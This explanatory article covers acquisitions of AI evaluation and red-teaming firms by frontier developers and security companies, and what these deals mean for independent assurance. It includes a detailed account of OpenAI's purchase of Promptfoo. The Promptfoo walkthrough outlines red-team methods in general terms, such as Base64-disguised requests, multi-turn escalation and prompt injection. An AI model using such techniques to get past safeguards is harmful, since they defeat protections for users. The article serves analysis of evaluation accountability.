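# Acquisitions of AI evaluation and red-teaming companies by frontier developers

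## What evaluation tools do and what makes an assessment independent

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They test their models before and after release, as do governments, customers and researchers. An evaluation, or eval, is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. In red teaming, testers try to make the system fail so they can find its weaknesses before malicious users do. Other companies sell test software, sets of test questions and expert judgement for this work, and frontier developers have started to acquire these companies or parts of them. OpenAI, for example, bought Promptfoo, which makes red-teaming software. In other deals, the developer hired a testing company's staff without acquiring its product, or bought only a stake in the company.

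People outside a developer often want independent assurance, meaning a judgement they can rely on because the developer could not determine the result. In a keynote quoted in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, objected that at present "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". A developer that buys its tester moves closer to that arrangement, but it also brings people who are good at finding faults into closer contact with those who can fix them.

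### One test from start to finish

Before testing whether a chat model will help a swindler write convincing messages to a bank's customers, someone has to decide what "help" means. This includes whether a message in clumsy English counts, and whether a model fails if it gives in only after a long conversation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union for outside testers, puts this step first because the purpose of a test shapes every later choice. The guidance covers automated tests of capability, not red teaming, but a red-team attack goes through much the same stages.

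The next part of an evaluation is the test cases, such as 200 requests for fraudulent messages. If the requests are public, a model may have been trained on them and do better on them than on new ones, so many testers keep theirs private. Secrecy doesn't help against people who can see the cases, which is one reason it matters who owns them. It also doesn't fully solve the problem. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market of developers, testers and buyers, and found that private test items narrowed the gap between scores and users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. They offer the simulation as a source of hypotheses rather than a forecast.

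The tester then has to word the attack. The model will probably refuse a blunt request, so the tester claims to be training bank staff or splits the job into harmless-looking parts. A tester who stops after ten tries may describe a model quite differently from one who persists for a week. Capability tests have a similar step, called elicitation, in which the tester adjusts prompts and settings until the model shows what it can do. The Network warns against tuning these on the same items that produce the final result. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five items for exploration, 70–80% of the items for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% for the reported score.

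The developer usually decides which version of the model a tester gets, whether its safeguards are on, and whether the tester can read the model's reasoning as well as its answer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most outside evaluators in late 2025 had only the same access as an ordinary user.

A grader then decides which responses pass. The grader can be a fixed rule, a person, or another AI model applying written criteria. If the model adds a warning about fraud but still writes the message, a lenient grader passes the response and a strict one fails it. Changing the grader can therefore improve the score without any change to the model. For this reason, the Network asks testers to check an AI grader against human judgements on a sample and to keep records of the grader's work.

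The tester must also choose how to turn passes and failures into a score. If the tester sends each of the 200 requests ten times, and the model writes the scam message exactly once in each set of ten, the average failure rate is 10%. If a request counts as failed whenever the model fails at least once, the rate is 100%. Both figures are correct, but they give different impressions of the model.

The reader of an evaluation report, perhaps a regulator, an insurer or a business customer, can seldom repeat the test, and tends to learn what it covered but not who paid for it. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems from 0 to 2 for how fully they disclosed the circumstances of the evaluation. The average disclosure score was 1.25 for what the evaluation covered, 0.35 for the testers' access and resources, and 0.15 for how the testers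 were chosen and paid.

Control over these stages varies with the arrangement. The table shows three common ones in simplified form.

| Stage | Developer tests its own model | Outside evaluator tests it under contract | Company tests its own application with bought software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases | Developer | Evaluator | Company, often starting from the software's stock cases |
| Attack or question | Developer | Evaluator | Largely the software maker |
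| Model version and access | Developer | Developer | Company for the application, developer for the model inside it |
| Grader and score | Developer | Evaluator | Software maker's defaults, unless the company changes them |
| Report | Developer | Evaluator, sometimes with the developer's approval | Company |
| Main reader | Developer and public | Developer and public | Company |

If a model's developer buys the company that makes the evaluation software, the developer then supplies the model, the built-in attacks and the default grader. Customers who test the model with that software may not notice the change and may still believe they are running their own check.

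### The businesses behind the tests

The companies that news reports tend to group together as "AI testing companies" make different kinds of products. An evaluation library is code that sends test cases to a model, stores the answers and runs the grader. Red-teaming software also generates the attacks, usually in large numbers and many variations. An observability platform records and scores what an AI application does after release, while real people use it. A guardrail product sits between the user and the model and blocks dangerous inputs or outputs. It is a safeguard, not a test, but a vendor may sell both and can then use any weakness the test finds to help sell the guardrail.

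Benchmark makers write the test cases and the scoring rule, but don't have to run the tests themselves. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists the sometimes blurred boundary between developing an evaluation and conducting it among the field's difficulties. Other evaluators, such as the research organisations METR and Apollo Research, choose the tests, run them, interpret the results and issue conclusions under their own names. If a developer buys one of these evaluators, the public loses an independent source of judgements, whereas buying a library changes only who owns a tool.

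Most customers of the software companies want to test their own applications rather than get an independent judgment. An insurer with a claims chatbot, for example, wants to know whether the chatbot will leak a policyholder's details when it runs with the insurer's own instructions and customer data. The insurer wants private tests that it can repeat after every change, and it has good reason to test carefully because it will bear much of the loss from a leak. The public wants to know about the underlying model, but the developer, which knows the most about that model, has a commercial interest in how it is assessed.

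ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, classifies assessments by who performs them. A first-party assessor is the organisation that provides the thing being tested. A second-party assessor has a user's interest in it, as a buyer does. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. For example, an insurer is a first party when it tests its own chatbot and a second party when it tests the model it rents.

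Under a note in the standard, an assessment by an outside body that acts on the provider's behalf and under its control is still a first-party assessment. Once a developer buys a testing company, that company's tests of the developer's models are therefore first-party tests, whatever name is on the report. Its tests of a rival's models are harder to classify. The rival does not control the tester, so the formal condition for independence may well hold, but the tester's owner gains if the rival looks bad. ISO/IEC use a separate term, impartiality, for freedom from bias or conflicts of interest, and the owner's stake in the result puts the tester's impartiality in doubt.

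### Four kinds of independence

"Independent" can mean at least four things, and an assessment may have one without the others.

Financial independence means that the evaluator's income does not depend on the developer's goodwill. At a minimum, the evaluator's pay must not depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues think this rule is insufficient because an evaluator may still fear losing the next contract. They would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit. They also note that other fields consider a client a threat to a firm's independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. Evaluators would find it hard to stay below that threshold because there are so few frontier developers.

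An evaluator is organisationally independent of a developer if the developer does not own it, appoint its managers or direct its staff. A full purchase by the developer ends organisational independence.

An evaluator has methodological independence when it sets the tests and the grader. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, distinguish setting the rules of an evaluation, such as what counts as harm and how to score it, from contributing tasks or data within rules that others have set. They also ask who controls the computing power, funding and model access. Without these, an evaluator may be free to design a test but unable to run it. In the twelve African evaluation projects they studied, control over design without control over these resources gave at most partial independence.

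Editorial independence is an evaluator's power to decide what to publish and when. Without it, its findings may be honest but never read by anyone outside the developer.

The terms in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) show that an assessor can be independent in some ways but not others. An outside laboratory testing an unreleased OpenAI model is a separate organisation and applies its own methods. OpenAI offers to pay it regardless of the result, and some laboratories decline the money. But the contract extracts require the laboratory to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing, and they treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. The laboratory therefore has organisational and methodological independence, financial independence to a degree that depends on its other income, and little editorial independence before the model is public.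 OpenAI describes the review as a check on confidentiality and factual accuracy. Several laboratories have published reports after this review, but outsiders cannot see any reports that OpenAI did not approve.

### Forms of deal, and what an open-source licence protects

In a full purchase, the buyer gets the whole company, including its staff, code, data, customer contracts and name. It can then develop the product, neglect it or shut it down. An acqui-hire is a deal made mainly to get the staff. The product usually shuts down, and customers have to find another even though the buyer never wanted to control their tests. A minority stake, which is less than half the shares, need not bring control, but it may come with a board seat, a veto over certain decisions or a large commercial contract. A company that depends on that contract for its income will heed its investor, however small the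 stake. Under a service contract, the developer buys work but no shares. The terms determine who chooses the tests and who may publish, and a sufficiently tight contract can leave an outside firm under the developer's control in the ISO/IEC sense.

Many evaluation tools are open source, so anyone can read, use, change and share the code, subject to the licence's conditions. An acquisition does not normally remove those rights for versions already released under common licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0. Users who distrust the new owner can maintain a separate copy, called a fork.

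An open-source licence doesn't require anyone to fix faults, write new tests or accept outsiders' improvements. An owner that holds the copyright can release later versions on other terms, and generally also keeps the project's name and any paid online service. A sale transfers stewardship, meaning control over the project's code, releases, roadmap and name. Stewardship matters more for red-teaming software than for most programs because attacks become outdated, and a fork will test new models only with old attacks if nobody writes new ones. Open code still offers one protection, since anyone can read the default grader and see whether it changed after the sale.

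### Two claims and the evidence for them

Claims that ownership erodes assurance and that it improves safety work can both be true of the same acquisition. A developer may find and fix more problems after buying an evaluation company, while outsiders may have less reason to trust the company's results.

The clearest evidence that an acquisition had eroded a tester's independence would be a change in its conduct after the deal, such as grading the owner's models more leniently, holding back a finding, or giving worse support for testing rivals' products. Loss of access would also count if outsiders had relied on the tester and could not replace it. Experience in other industries carries some weight. Brundage and colleagues point to the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about letting a manufacturer certify itself, and to Enron for what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue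 from a few large clients. However, a company that only sold software to businesses had few public judgements to compromise, and the damage is small if outsiders can still run its tests and get the same results. The absence of a known scandal proves little, because reports in this field include so little information about pay and selection.

A press release about integration is weak evidence that ownership improves safety work, because it shows only an intention. A named flaw that the acquired team found and the developer repaired before release would be much better evidence, though it would leave open whether the developer needed to own the team. No developer owns the government institutes that test models in the United Kingdom and the United States, but according to Brundage and colleagues, the institutes found safety problems in models before release, and developers then dealt with them.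 OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* likewise attributes "concrete improvements" in the company's systems to work with the two institutes.

The case for evaluators working closely with a developer is stronger when a test needs equipment that outsiders lack. OpenAI tested how dangerous gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, might become if a malicious user retrained it. It ran the experiments itself and asked outsiders to review the methods, reasoning that few organisations beyond the major laboratories have the infrastructure to repeat them. An acquired team could have worked on the experiments directly, but the outside reviewers still got the final procedure changed.

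## Who has bought the evaluation and AI security companies

Frontier developers have made some of the best-known purchases of AI testing companies, but other buyers have acquired more of these companies. Most of those buyers sell security software. Among the rest, one monitors business software, one distributes tools for data scientists, and one is a holding company that wanted the testers for its own use.

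The table lists fifteen deals from April 2025 to October 2026. A deal qualifies if the target sold a way of testing, scoring or monitoring AI models or applications, even if it also sold guardrails. Four developer deals are looser matches because the target's main business was something else, but they are included because discussions of the subject often mention them. The table counts minority stakes and hires of a company's leaders as well as full purchases. The list is incomplete, and the missing deals are mostly those by security and data companies, so the count for buyers other than developers is a minimum.

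| Date | Target | What it sold | Buyer | Buyer's business | Reported price | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 2025 | Context.ai | Evaluation and analytics for AI applications | OpenAI | Frontier developer | – | Product closed |
| Jun 2025 | Scale AI | Labelled training data (loose match) | Meta, minority stake | Frontier developer | About $14.3bn | Still a separate company |
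| Jun 2025 | Invariant Labs | Monitoring and protection of AI agents | Snyk | Security | – | – |
| Aug 2025 | Humanloop | Testing and comparison of language models | Anthropic, staff only | Frontier developer | No purchase | Product closed |
| Sep 2025 | Statsig | Product analytics (loose match) | OpenAI | Frontier developer | $1.1bn | Chief executive took a senior OpenAI post |
| Sep 2025 | Lakera | Guardrails and red teaming | Check Point | Security | $300m (estimate) | Became Check Point's AI research centre in Zurich |
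| Nov 2025 | SPLX | Red teaming | Zscaler | Security | – | Technology joins Zscaler's platform |
| Dec 2025 | Neptune | Tracking of training runs (loose match) | OpenAI | Frontier developer | – | Product closed |
| Mar 2026 | Promptfoo | Red teaming and evaluation | OpenAI | Frontier developer | Undisclosed | Technology joins OpenAI's platform; OpenAI promised to continue the open-source project |
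| May 2026 | Deepchecks | Evaluation and monitoring | Check Point | Security | $10–20m (estimate) | Team works on Check Point's own agents |
| Aug 2026 | Virtue AI | Red teaming and guardrails | Fortinet | Security | – | Technology joins Fortinet's products |
| Aug 2026 | Enkrypt | Red teaming and guardrails | Anaconda | Data science software | – | – |
| Aug 2026 | Arize | Evaluation and observability | Dynatrace | Observability | $915m | Joins Dynatrace's platform under the same chief executive |
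| Sep 2026 | Haize Labs | Red teaming, evaluation and guardrails | Beacon | Holding company | Undisclosed | Team became Beacon's research group |
| Oct 2026 | Opaque Systems | Confidential computing (loose match) | Anthropic | Frontier developer | – | Company winding down |

Excluding the loose matches, developers made three of the eleven deals, security companies made five, including two by Check Point, and Dynatrace, Anaconda and Beacon made one each. With the loose matches included, developers made seven of fifteen. Ynetnews' *Check Point acquires Lakera for $300 million to bolster AI security features* mentions three more purchases by security companies: Cato Networks bought Aim, SentinelOne bought Prompt Security and Tenable bought Apex. These are not in the table because the acquired companies mainly protected other companies' use of AI.

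The market is consolidating, but frontier developers have made only a minority of the deals. They account for most of the known spending only if Scale AI, which supplies training data, counts as an evaluation company. Meta's stake in Scale AI cost many times more than all the other deals with a known price combined. Among companies that more clearly do evaluation or AI security, every deal with a published price or estimate had a buyer other than a frontier developer.

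The number of deals also doesn't show how widely customers use each product. When OpenAI announced its purchase of Promptfoo, it wrote that more than 25% of Fortune 500 companies trusted Promptfoo's tools. Buying one widely used product can bring more routine AI testing under a developer's ownership than buying several little-known startups.

### The loose matches and the developers' other purchases

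The Information describes Statsig as a product analytics startup. Such software lets a company show two versions of a feature to different groups of users and compare what they do. OpenAI could use it to learn whether people prefer a new version of ChatGPT, but not whether the model would help someone commit fraud. Statsig's chief executive, Vijaye Raji, became chief technology officer of OpenAI's applications business, which suggests that OpenAI wanted help running consumer products.

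Neptune's software recorded measurements during model training, so its users were the people building the model. Scale AI ran evaluations, but most of its revenue came from human-labelled training data.

Opaque's business is the furthest from evaluation. It sells confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in a protected part of the hardware while a program works on it and can produce cryptographic evidence of which program ran. Intel Capital's *OPAQUE Raises $24M Series B at $300M Valuation to Advance Confidential AI*, an investor's announcement, promises customers proof that a system protected their data and enforced their policies. An insurer could use such proof to show that its claims chatbot ran the approved software under the approved rules, but it would have to check separately whether the rules were good and whether the chatbot gave bad advice while following them.

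Reports differ on what Anthropic got from Opaque Systems, a confidential AI startup. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems*, calls the deal an acquisition. 三村 (2026), in *Anthropic、機密AI企業Opaque Systemsの技術・人材を獲得*, reports that Anthropic took on the team while Opaque moved to close, and that Opaque's open-source work would continue. According to LeMagIT's *IA et informatique confidentielle* (2026), Anthropic wants the technology to make AI agents' work more secure. In May, before the deal, SiliconANGLE (2026) listed Anthropic among Opaque's customers.

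Anthropic's other recent deals had even less to do with testing AI. By February 2026 it had bought the company behind Bun, which runs JavaScript programs, and Vercept, which made an agent that operates a computer. SiliconANGLE (2026) counted Vercept as Anthropic's second acquisition, which leaves out Humanloop. This is consistent with City AM's *US giant Anthropic poaches British AI firm founders in OpenAI rivalry*, which reports Anthropic's position that it bought neither Humanloop nor its intellectual property. In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced its purchase of Stainless, whose software generates the code libraries that let programs use an online service.

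Stainless then told customers that it would close all its hosted products, and Alba and Luzzardi announced in *The Mendral team is joining Anthropic* that their tool for repairing faulty software builds would close too. Anthropic's deals have therefore ended products that had no effect on how anyone judged its models. When a developer buys a testing product and closes it, customers who relied on the test lose it whatever the motive, but the closure is weak evidence that the developer wanted to get rid of the test. A simpler explanation for all these cases is that the developer wanted the engineers and did not want to run a small side business.

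Google made a far larger security purchase when it completed its $32 billion acquisition of Wiz, according to Fixed Intel's *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (2026). Wiz protects companies' cloud systems in general, so it does not count as an evaluation or AI security company even under a loose definition. OpenAI may be next to buy a security firm. In The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business*, people familiar with the matter described early talks to buy Trail of Bits, which finds and fixes flaws in open-source software.

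### Why developers buy

OpenAI's stated reason for buying Promptfoo is commercial. Businesses that use AI agents need to test them before release and keep records for oversight, and OpenAI planned to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for running such agents. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) also describes the deal as part of a push to reduce corporate customers' risks. A bank that hesitates to give an agent access to its accounts may sign a contract sooner if the platform includes testing.

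Given this sales motive, OpenAI's business customers would be the first to benefit from better testing in Frontier, since their applications might leak less data or resist more attacks. The same staff and software could also improve OpenAI's tests of its most capable models before release, but the sales motive is no particular reason to expect that.

Developers also buy companies to get their staff. Anthropic told City AM that the Humanloop team's expertise would be "invaluable" for AI safety and tooling. Built In's *Anthropic Welcomes Humanloop Leadership and Talent to Its Team* reports that several engineers and researchers followed the three founders to Anthropic. Few people have spent years helping companies diagnose model failures, and a developer that hires a whole team gets people who already know how to work together.

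A developer may buy a supplier, rather than keep paying for its service, to secure the supplier for itself, as Anthropic did with Stainless. Stainless had generated every official Anthropic SDK since the early days of Anthropic's service, and hundreds of other companies used it too. After the purchase, other customers lost the hosted product. There is no sign that a developer has bought an evaluation company to deprive a rival of it, but buying one and then closing it would have that effect whatever the intention.

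In an article reposted by longform.social, Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research describes such acquisitions as natural in a growing industry, where large model companies buy small innovators and offer their products to a wider market. This description fits Promptfoo fairly well but fits Humanloop badly, since Humanloop's product was not offered to a wider market.

### Why security and software companies buy

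A security company can sell AI testing to customers who already buy its other products, such as firewalls. Check Point's chief executive, Nadav Zafrir, gave roughly this reason for the Lakera deal, saying in a statement carried by MergerLinks (2025) that AI "introduces new attack surfaces". Fortinet will use Virtue AI's red teaming and guardrails to extend its own AI security products, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (2026). Zscaler had similar plans for SPLX, according to a SecurityWeek summary reposted on show.it.

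Cybersecurity companies were buying startups long before anyone sold red-teaming software for chatbots. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* counted 426 security deals in 2025, of which 13 involved AI companies, up from eight the year before. In one month of that year, SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (2025) found 45 deals, most of them small purchases of technology or talent. Kroll's *Cybersecurity Sector Update* (2026) put the disclosed value of security deals in the first quarter of 2026 at $2.2 billion, about half of it from Check Point, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. An AI testing startup has more potential buyers in the security industry than among the few frontier developers.

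Check Point's purchase of Deepchecks had a different purpose from its purchase of Lakera. Deepchecks sold software for evaluating and monitoring AI, and Check Point told CTech (2026) that the startup's technology and engineers would help it develop autonomous agents to manage companies' network security. The team would move from helping others check their AI systems to helping its new owner build them. Critics worry about this change when frontier developers buy such companies, though Check Point is not a frontier developer itself.

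Dynatrace sells software that shows companies whether their computer systems are working. Arize's main product does something similar for AI agents. It traces each step an agent takes and each outside tool it uses, locates delays and errors, and estimates how often the answers are made up or wrong. One of Dynatrace's reasons for the acquisition is that it expects the market to exceed $10 billion by 2030, according to *Dynatrace Boosts Its AI Observability Portfolio With Arize Acquisition* (Whiting, 2026). After the acquisition, a customer whose claims chatbot gives slow, wrong answers could see in one place whether the fault lies in the model, the database or the network.

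Beacon bought Haize Labs mainly for its own use. Beacon owns 45 companies that make software for businesses such as campgrounds and construction firms, and it is adding AI to their products. *Beacon buys New York's Haize Labs to boost AI reliability* (Nichols, 2026) reports that Haize had helped Anthropic, OpenAI and others test and improve their AI, but that its work with family restaurants and immigration law firms was part of what attracted Beacon.

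### Why founders sell

Some of the sellers were small companies with limited money. Deepchecks had raised about $14 million since 2019, and Security Boulevard's *Check Point Acquires Deepchecks as It Builds Out Agentic Security Platform* (2026) cites CTech's estimate that it sold for between $10 million and $20 million. At the low end of that range, its investors as a group would have lost money. Humanloop had raised $7.91 million, and it told clients in July 2025 that it would shut down its platform after entering "a process to be acquired". Without a sale, companies in this position may have had to close.

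Arize was in a much stronger position. Dynatrace agreed to pay $915 million for it, about $815 million in cash and the rest in share awards for employees who stayed. Arize's chief executive, Jason Lopatecki, said the sale would combine AI evaluation with the monitoring of ordinary software in one system. He may well be sincere, but the money could also have been a motive.

Leonard Tang, who ran Haize Labs, gave a more unusual reason for the sale. He said in a statement that the "Fortune 500 will have no shortage of AI" and that the harder problem was to make AI useful to the businesses where most people work (Dina, 2026, *Beacon buys Haize Labs to stop its AI agents going wrong*). Founders rarely say publicly that they sold because they needed money, so such statements deserve some caution. But Haize had run a free programme for small businesses before the sale, which is a little evidence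 for his explanation.

### How the buyers' conflicts of interest differ

A developer that owns a testing company gains when its own models pass or its rivals' fail. A security company has no such stake in any one model, but if it also sells guardrails, it gains when tests find many weaknesses.

Suppose an insurer tests its claims chatbot with 200 attacks and 30 succeed. The security company that supplied the test then offers a guardrail, and in a second run only two attacks succeed. If the same company wrote both the attacks and the guardrail, the second result may greatly overstate the improvement, because the guardrail may block those attacks but do far worse against anyone else's. The insurer could check by running a second company's attacks, but only if it knew there was a reason to.

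Exaggerated danger is fairly easy to catch, because someone at the insurer can read the response behind each alarm and see whether it is harmless. A lenient test is harder to catch, because an attack that nobody tried leaves no response to read. Model makers have an interest in lenient tests, so customers are less likely to notice the errors that this conflict of interest causes. A security company can also make a test too lenient, by leaving out the attacks that its guardrail cannot stop.

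Dynatrace gains when companies monitor more of their systems with its software, and it has little obvious reason to care which developer's model scores better. It may encourage customers to record more data than necessary, which costs money and may reduce privacy. For a company that wants to compare models from several developers, this is probably the least troublesome of these conflicts of interest.

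The main concern with Beacon's purchase of Haize is that Haize's former clients may lose an outside tester if the team now works only for Beacon. OpenAI and Anthropic would then have one fewer red-teaming firm to hire, although neither bought it. When the former Haize team tests software from one of Beacon's companies, it is doing first-party testing in the ISO/IEC sense, much as a developer's own staff do.

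Customers who distrust a tool owned by a model maker can look for one that no model maker owns. After the Promptfoo deal, the market research firm Sacra suggested in *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition* that companies using several developers' models might turn to neutral alternatives such as SPLX and Noma Security. Zscaler already owned SPLX by then. SPLX could still compare OpenAI's and Anthropic's models neutrally, but a customer would be unwise to rely on it to compare Zscaler's guardrails with Check Point's.

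### Whether merger authorities see these deals

In the United States, companies must notify the federal competition authorities before completing a purchase above a certain value. The Federal Trade Commission adjusts this threshold each year and raised it from $126.4 million in 2025 to $133.9 million in 2026. For deals between $133.9 million and $535.5 million, the duty to notify also depends on the companies' sales and assets. A young software company may have sales or assets so small that buying it doesn't require notification, even at a price in this range.

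Deepchecks' estimated price is far below the 2026 filing threshold. Promptfoo's price is unknown, but investors reportedly valued the company at $86 million in July 2025, and OpenAI would have had to pay about 56% more than that to reach the threshold. Anthropic's recruitment of the Humanloop team would not ordinarily need a filing, because a job offer is not a purchase of shares or assets. Lakera's estimated $300 million is above the threshold, but Lakera is Swiss and Check Point is Israeli, and the US rules exempt many deals between foreign companies that do little business in the US.

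Statsig and Arize were both well above the upper figure. Dynatrace's purchase of Arize was subject to regulatory review. *Dynatrace completes Arize acquisition for AI observability* (Daws, 2026) reported the deal's completion on 2 October, seven weeks after the announcement.

The authorities may investigate a deal below the threshold, but only if they hear of it and decide it is worth investigating. Even then, the test under US merger law is whether the purchase may substantially lessen competition. A developer might face questions if it bought the only good test of its kind and refused to sell it to rivals, but probably not if it bought one of a dozen competing red-teaming tools, even if every customer of that tool had chosen it for its independence.

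### Evaluators that remain outside

The deals have moved a good deal of testing software and many skilled people to new owners, but none of the fifteen targets was an evaluator like METR or Apollo Research. These evaluators publish judgements on frontier models under their own names, and the public relies on them most for a second opinion. METR is a non-profit and has no shares to sell, though a developer could still hire its staff. Noma Security, one of the neutral alternatives that Sacra named, is not on the list either, and Trail of Bits was only in early talks with OpenAI when The Information reported on them.

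## OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo

Ian Webster started Promptfoo while he led the team at the chat service Discord that built products on large language models. He found that ordinary security scanners could not detect when a chatbot promised users things it had no authority to give. He wrote his own tool on nights and weekends, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*. The first version came out in May 2023, and Webster and Michael D'Angelo founded a company around it in 2024.

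Promptfoo first raised $5 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and individual investors. Insight Partners led a second round of $18.4 million in July 2025, which brought the total to about $23.4 million. SecurityWeek, citing PitchBook data, reported a valuation of $86 million after that round. OpenAI announced on 9 March 2026 that it was buying the company, which by then had 23 staff. In a note dated 16 March, Promptfoo stated on its project page that it had joined OpenAI.

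In July 2025, Promptfoo reported that it had 125,000 developers as users and that more than 30 Fortune 500 companies ran its enterprise platform. Eight months later, Webster and D'Angelo's *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* reported more than 350,000 developers, 130,000 of them active each month, and teams at more than a quarter of the Fortune 500. That is more than 125 companies, but the figure probably includes teams that use the free tool, so it does not show that the number of enterprise customers had quadrupled.

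OpenAI planned to build automated tests into Frontier, its platform for AI agents. The tests would look for data leaks, misuse of tools and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. One reason Webster and D'Angelo gave for the deal was that they expected to get access to research on OpenAI's models and the systems that run them, and to build Promptfoo's technology into both.

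OpenAI promised to continue the open-source project, and according to The Next Web it also pledged to keep the current licence and support existing customers. Webster and D'Angelo promised that the tool would keep working with many developers' models. The promises have no end date, and no outsider can enforce them. They also don't cover whether new attacks will go into the free tool, into Frontier, or into both, so OpenAI could keep every promise and still let the free tool fall behind.

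### What happens in a red-team run

Suppose an insurer wants to use Promptfoo to test its claims chatbot, which runs on a model from Anthropic. It writes a configuration file that names the target, describes the chatbot's purpose and lists the kinds of failure to look for. Promptfoo tests for each kind of failure with a piece of code called a plugin. One plugin tries to extract personal data, and another tries to get the chatbot to agree to a contract. Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* lists about a hundred plugins. OpenAI now controls which of them are in the default set, and a user who accepts that set may overlook risks it omits. But the insurer can add any plugin on the list or write its own.

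A language model then writes the attacks from the description of the chatbot, five for each plugin by default. If one in ten attacks of a certain kind would succeed, and the attempts are independent, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that all five will fail and the insurer will miss the problem. With fifty attacks, that chance falls to about 0.5%. The insurer can raise the number, but each attack takes time and costs money.

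OpenAI can also choose the default model that writes the attacks. The configuration guide lists GPT-5 as the default, and Promptfoo recommends staying with an OpenAI model because some developers, such as Anthropic, may close the account of a customer who generates harmful test cases. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, so Promptfoo's staff, who now work for OpenAI, will have to choose another default.

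Next, the tool changes how it delivers the attacks, using methods Promptfoo calls strategies. One disguises a request in a code such as Base64, and another starts with innocent questions and asks increasingly harmful ones over several turns. An example configuration on DagsHub, a site for sharing code and data, gives a formula for the number of tests: attacks per plugin × plugins × (1 + strategies), where the 1 stands for the attacks in their original form. With ten plugins, five attacks each and two strategies, the insurer would run 5 × 10 × 3 = 150 tests.

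Much of this works only through Promptfoo's servers. According to Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy*, the plugins for harmful content, bias and particular industries, including insurance, need the hosted service, as do two of the three default strategies. The open-source licence protects the insurer's right to use and copy the code on its own computer, but does not give it a copy of the service. The insurer can read each attack it receives, but the code on its computer does not show how the server produced it. The owner could also change the hosted attacks without releasing a new version of the tool, so two runs a month apart could test different things. Anyone who forked the code would have to rebuild the service or do without these attacks.

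The tool sends the attacks to the chatbot from the insurer's own computer, so they don't pass through OpenAI on their way to Anthropic's model. However, OpenAI controls how many attacks a user of the free tool can send. According to Promptfoo's *Configuring Inference*, the limit applies even to people who supply their own models for writing attacks and grading.

Then a model grades the responses. If the insurer has connected an OpenAI account, the tool uses that account by default. If it hasn't connected any account, the tool sends the prompts and the chatbot's responses to Promptfoo's servers for grading. Either way, a company with an interest in the result supplies the default grader. The insurer can read the grader's full instructions using a feature listed in Promptfoo's *Release Notes* for December 2025. It can also add rules that take priority over the default ones, such as allowing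 the chatbot to explain how claims work but failing it if it promises a payment. Or it can use a different model as the grader, and Promptfoo's documentation gives one of Anthropic's Claude models as an example.

Promptfoo's instructions for replacing the grader are inconsistent. According to the configuration guide, one setting controls both the model that writes the attacks and the model that grades the responses, but according to the guide on inference, it controls only the grading. A user who changes the setting to get an independent test should check which models the tool called.

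Finally, the tool produces a report that ranks failures by severity. Each plugin has a default severity, which the insurer can override. If the tool's owner wanted a common weakness in its own models to look less urgent, it could lower the default from "critical" to "medium" while still reporting every failure. The reports can also recommend guardrails and changes to the chatbot's instructions, so an owner with its own agent platform could use them to recommend that platform.

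### What the owner can learn from other people's tests

An insurer that uses the hosted service to test its chatbot sends Promptfoo a description of the chatbot's purpose and an employee's email address. For grading, it also sends the attack, the chatbot's response and the criteria. If the chatbot runs on an Anthropic model, OpenAI's subsidiary could therefore learn what the insurer uses the model for and which attacks succeed against it. The tool also reports which commands and plugins people use, but not the text of their tests, and users can turn this reporting off.

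Promptfoo's *Privacy Notice* (2026) allows the company to share personal information with other companies in its corporate group, which now includes OpenAI. The notice doesn't cover data that Promptfoo processes on behalf of business customers, so the insurer would have to check its own contract. There is no evidence that OpenAI has used the data to compete with other developers.

Users who want to keep their tests private can connect their own models, avoid the plugins that need Promptfoo's servers, and switch off hosted generation, usage reports and sharing. Promptfoo's *Frequently asked questions* warns that these switches are not a firewall and recommends blocking outside connections as well. Customers who want to run every plugin without sending data to Promptfoo, an OpenAI subsidiary, have to buy its paid edition, which runs inside their own network.

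In an older copy of the same questions and answers, stored on DagsHub in 2025, Promptfoo answered with a plain no when asked whether the tool forwards calls to an intermediate server. The current answer is "By default, no", followed by a list of exceptions. The new answer is probably just more complete, rather than a sign of a change for the worse after the sale. Microsoft had documented a setting for turning off Promptfoo's hosted generation before OpenAI bought the company, so the hosted service already existed.

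### How an uneven grader can reverse a ranking

A grader that misses some failures can still rank models correctly if it misses the same share for each. If the shares differ, the ranking can be wrong. The table gives an example with invented numbers, in which the grader never raises a false alarm.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Attacks that truly succeed | 100 | 90 |
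| Share of these that the grader detects | 70% | 90% |
| Failures reported | 70 | 81 |
| Failures missed | 30 | 9 |

Model B is slightly safer than Model A, with a true failure rate of 9% compared with 10%. But the report lists failure rates of 7% for A and 8.1% for B, so a customer who relies on it will choose the less safe model.

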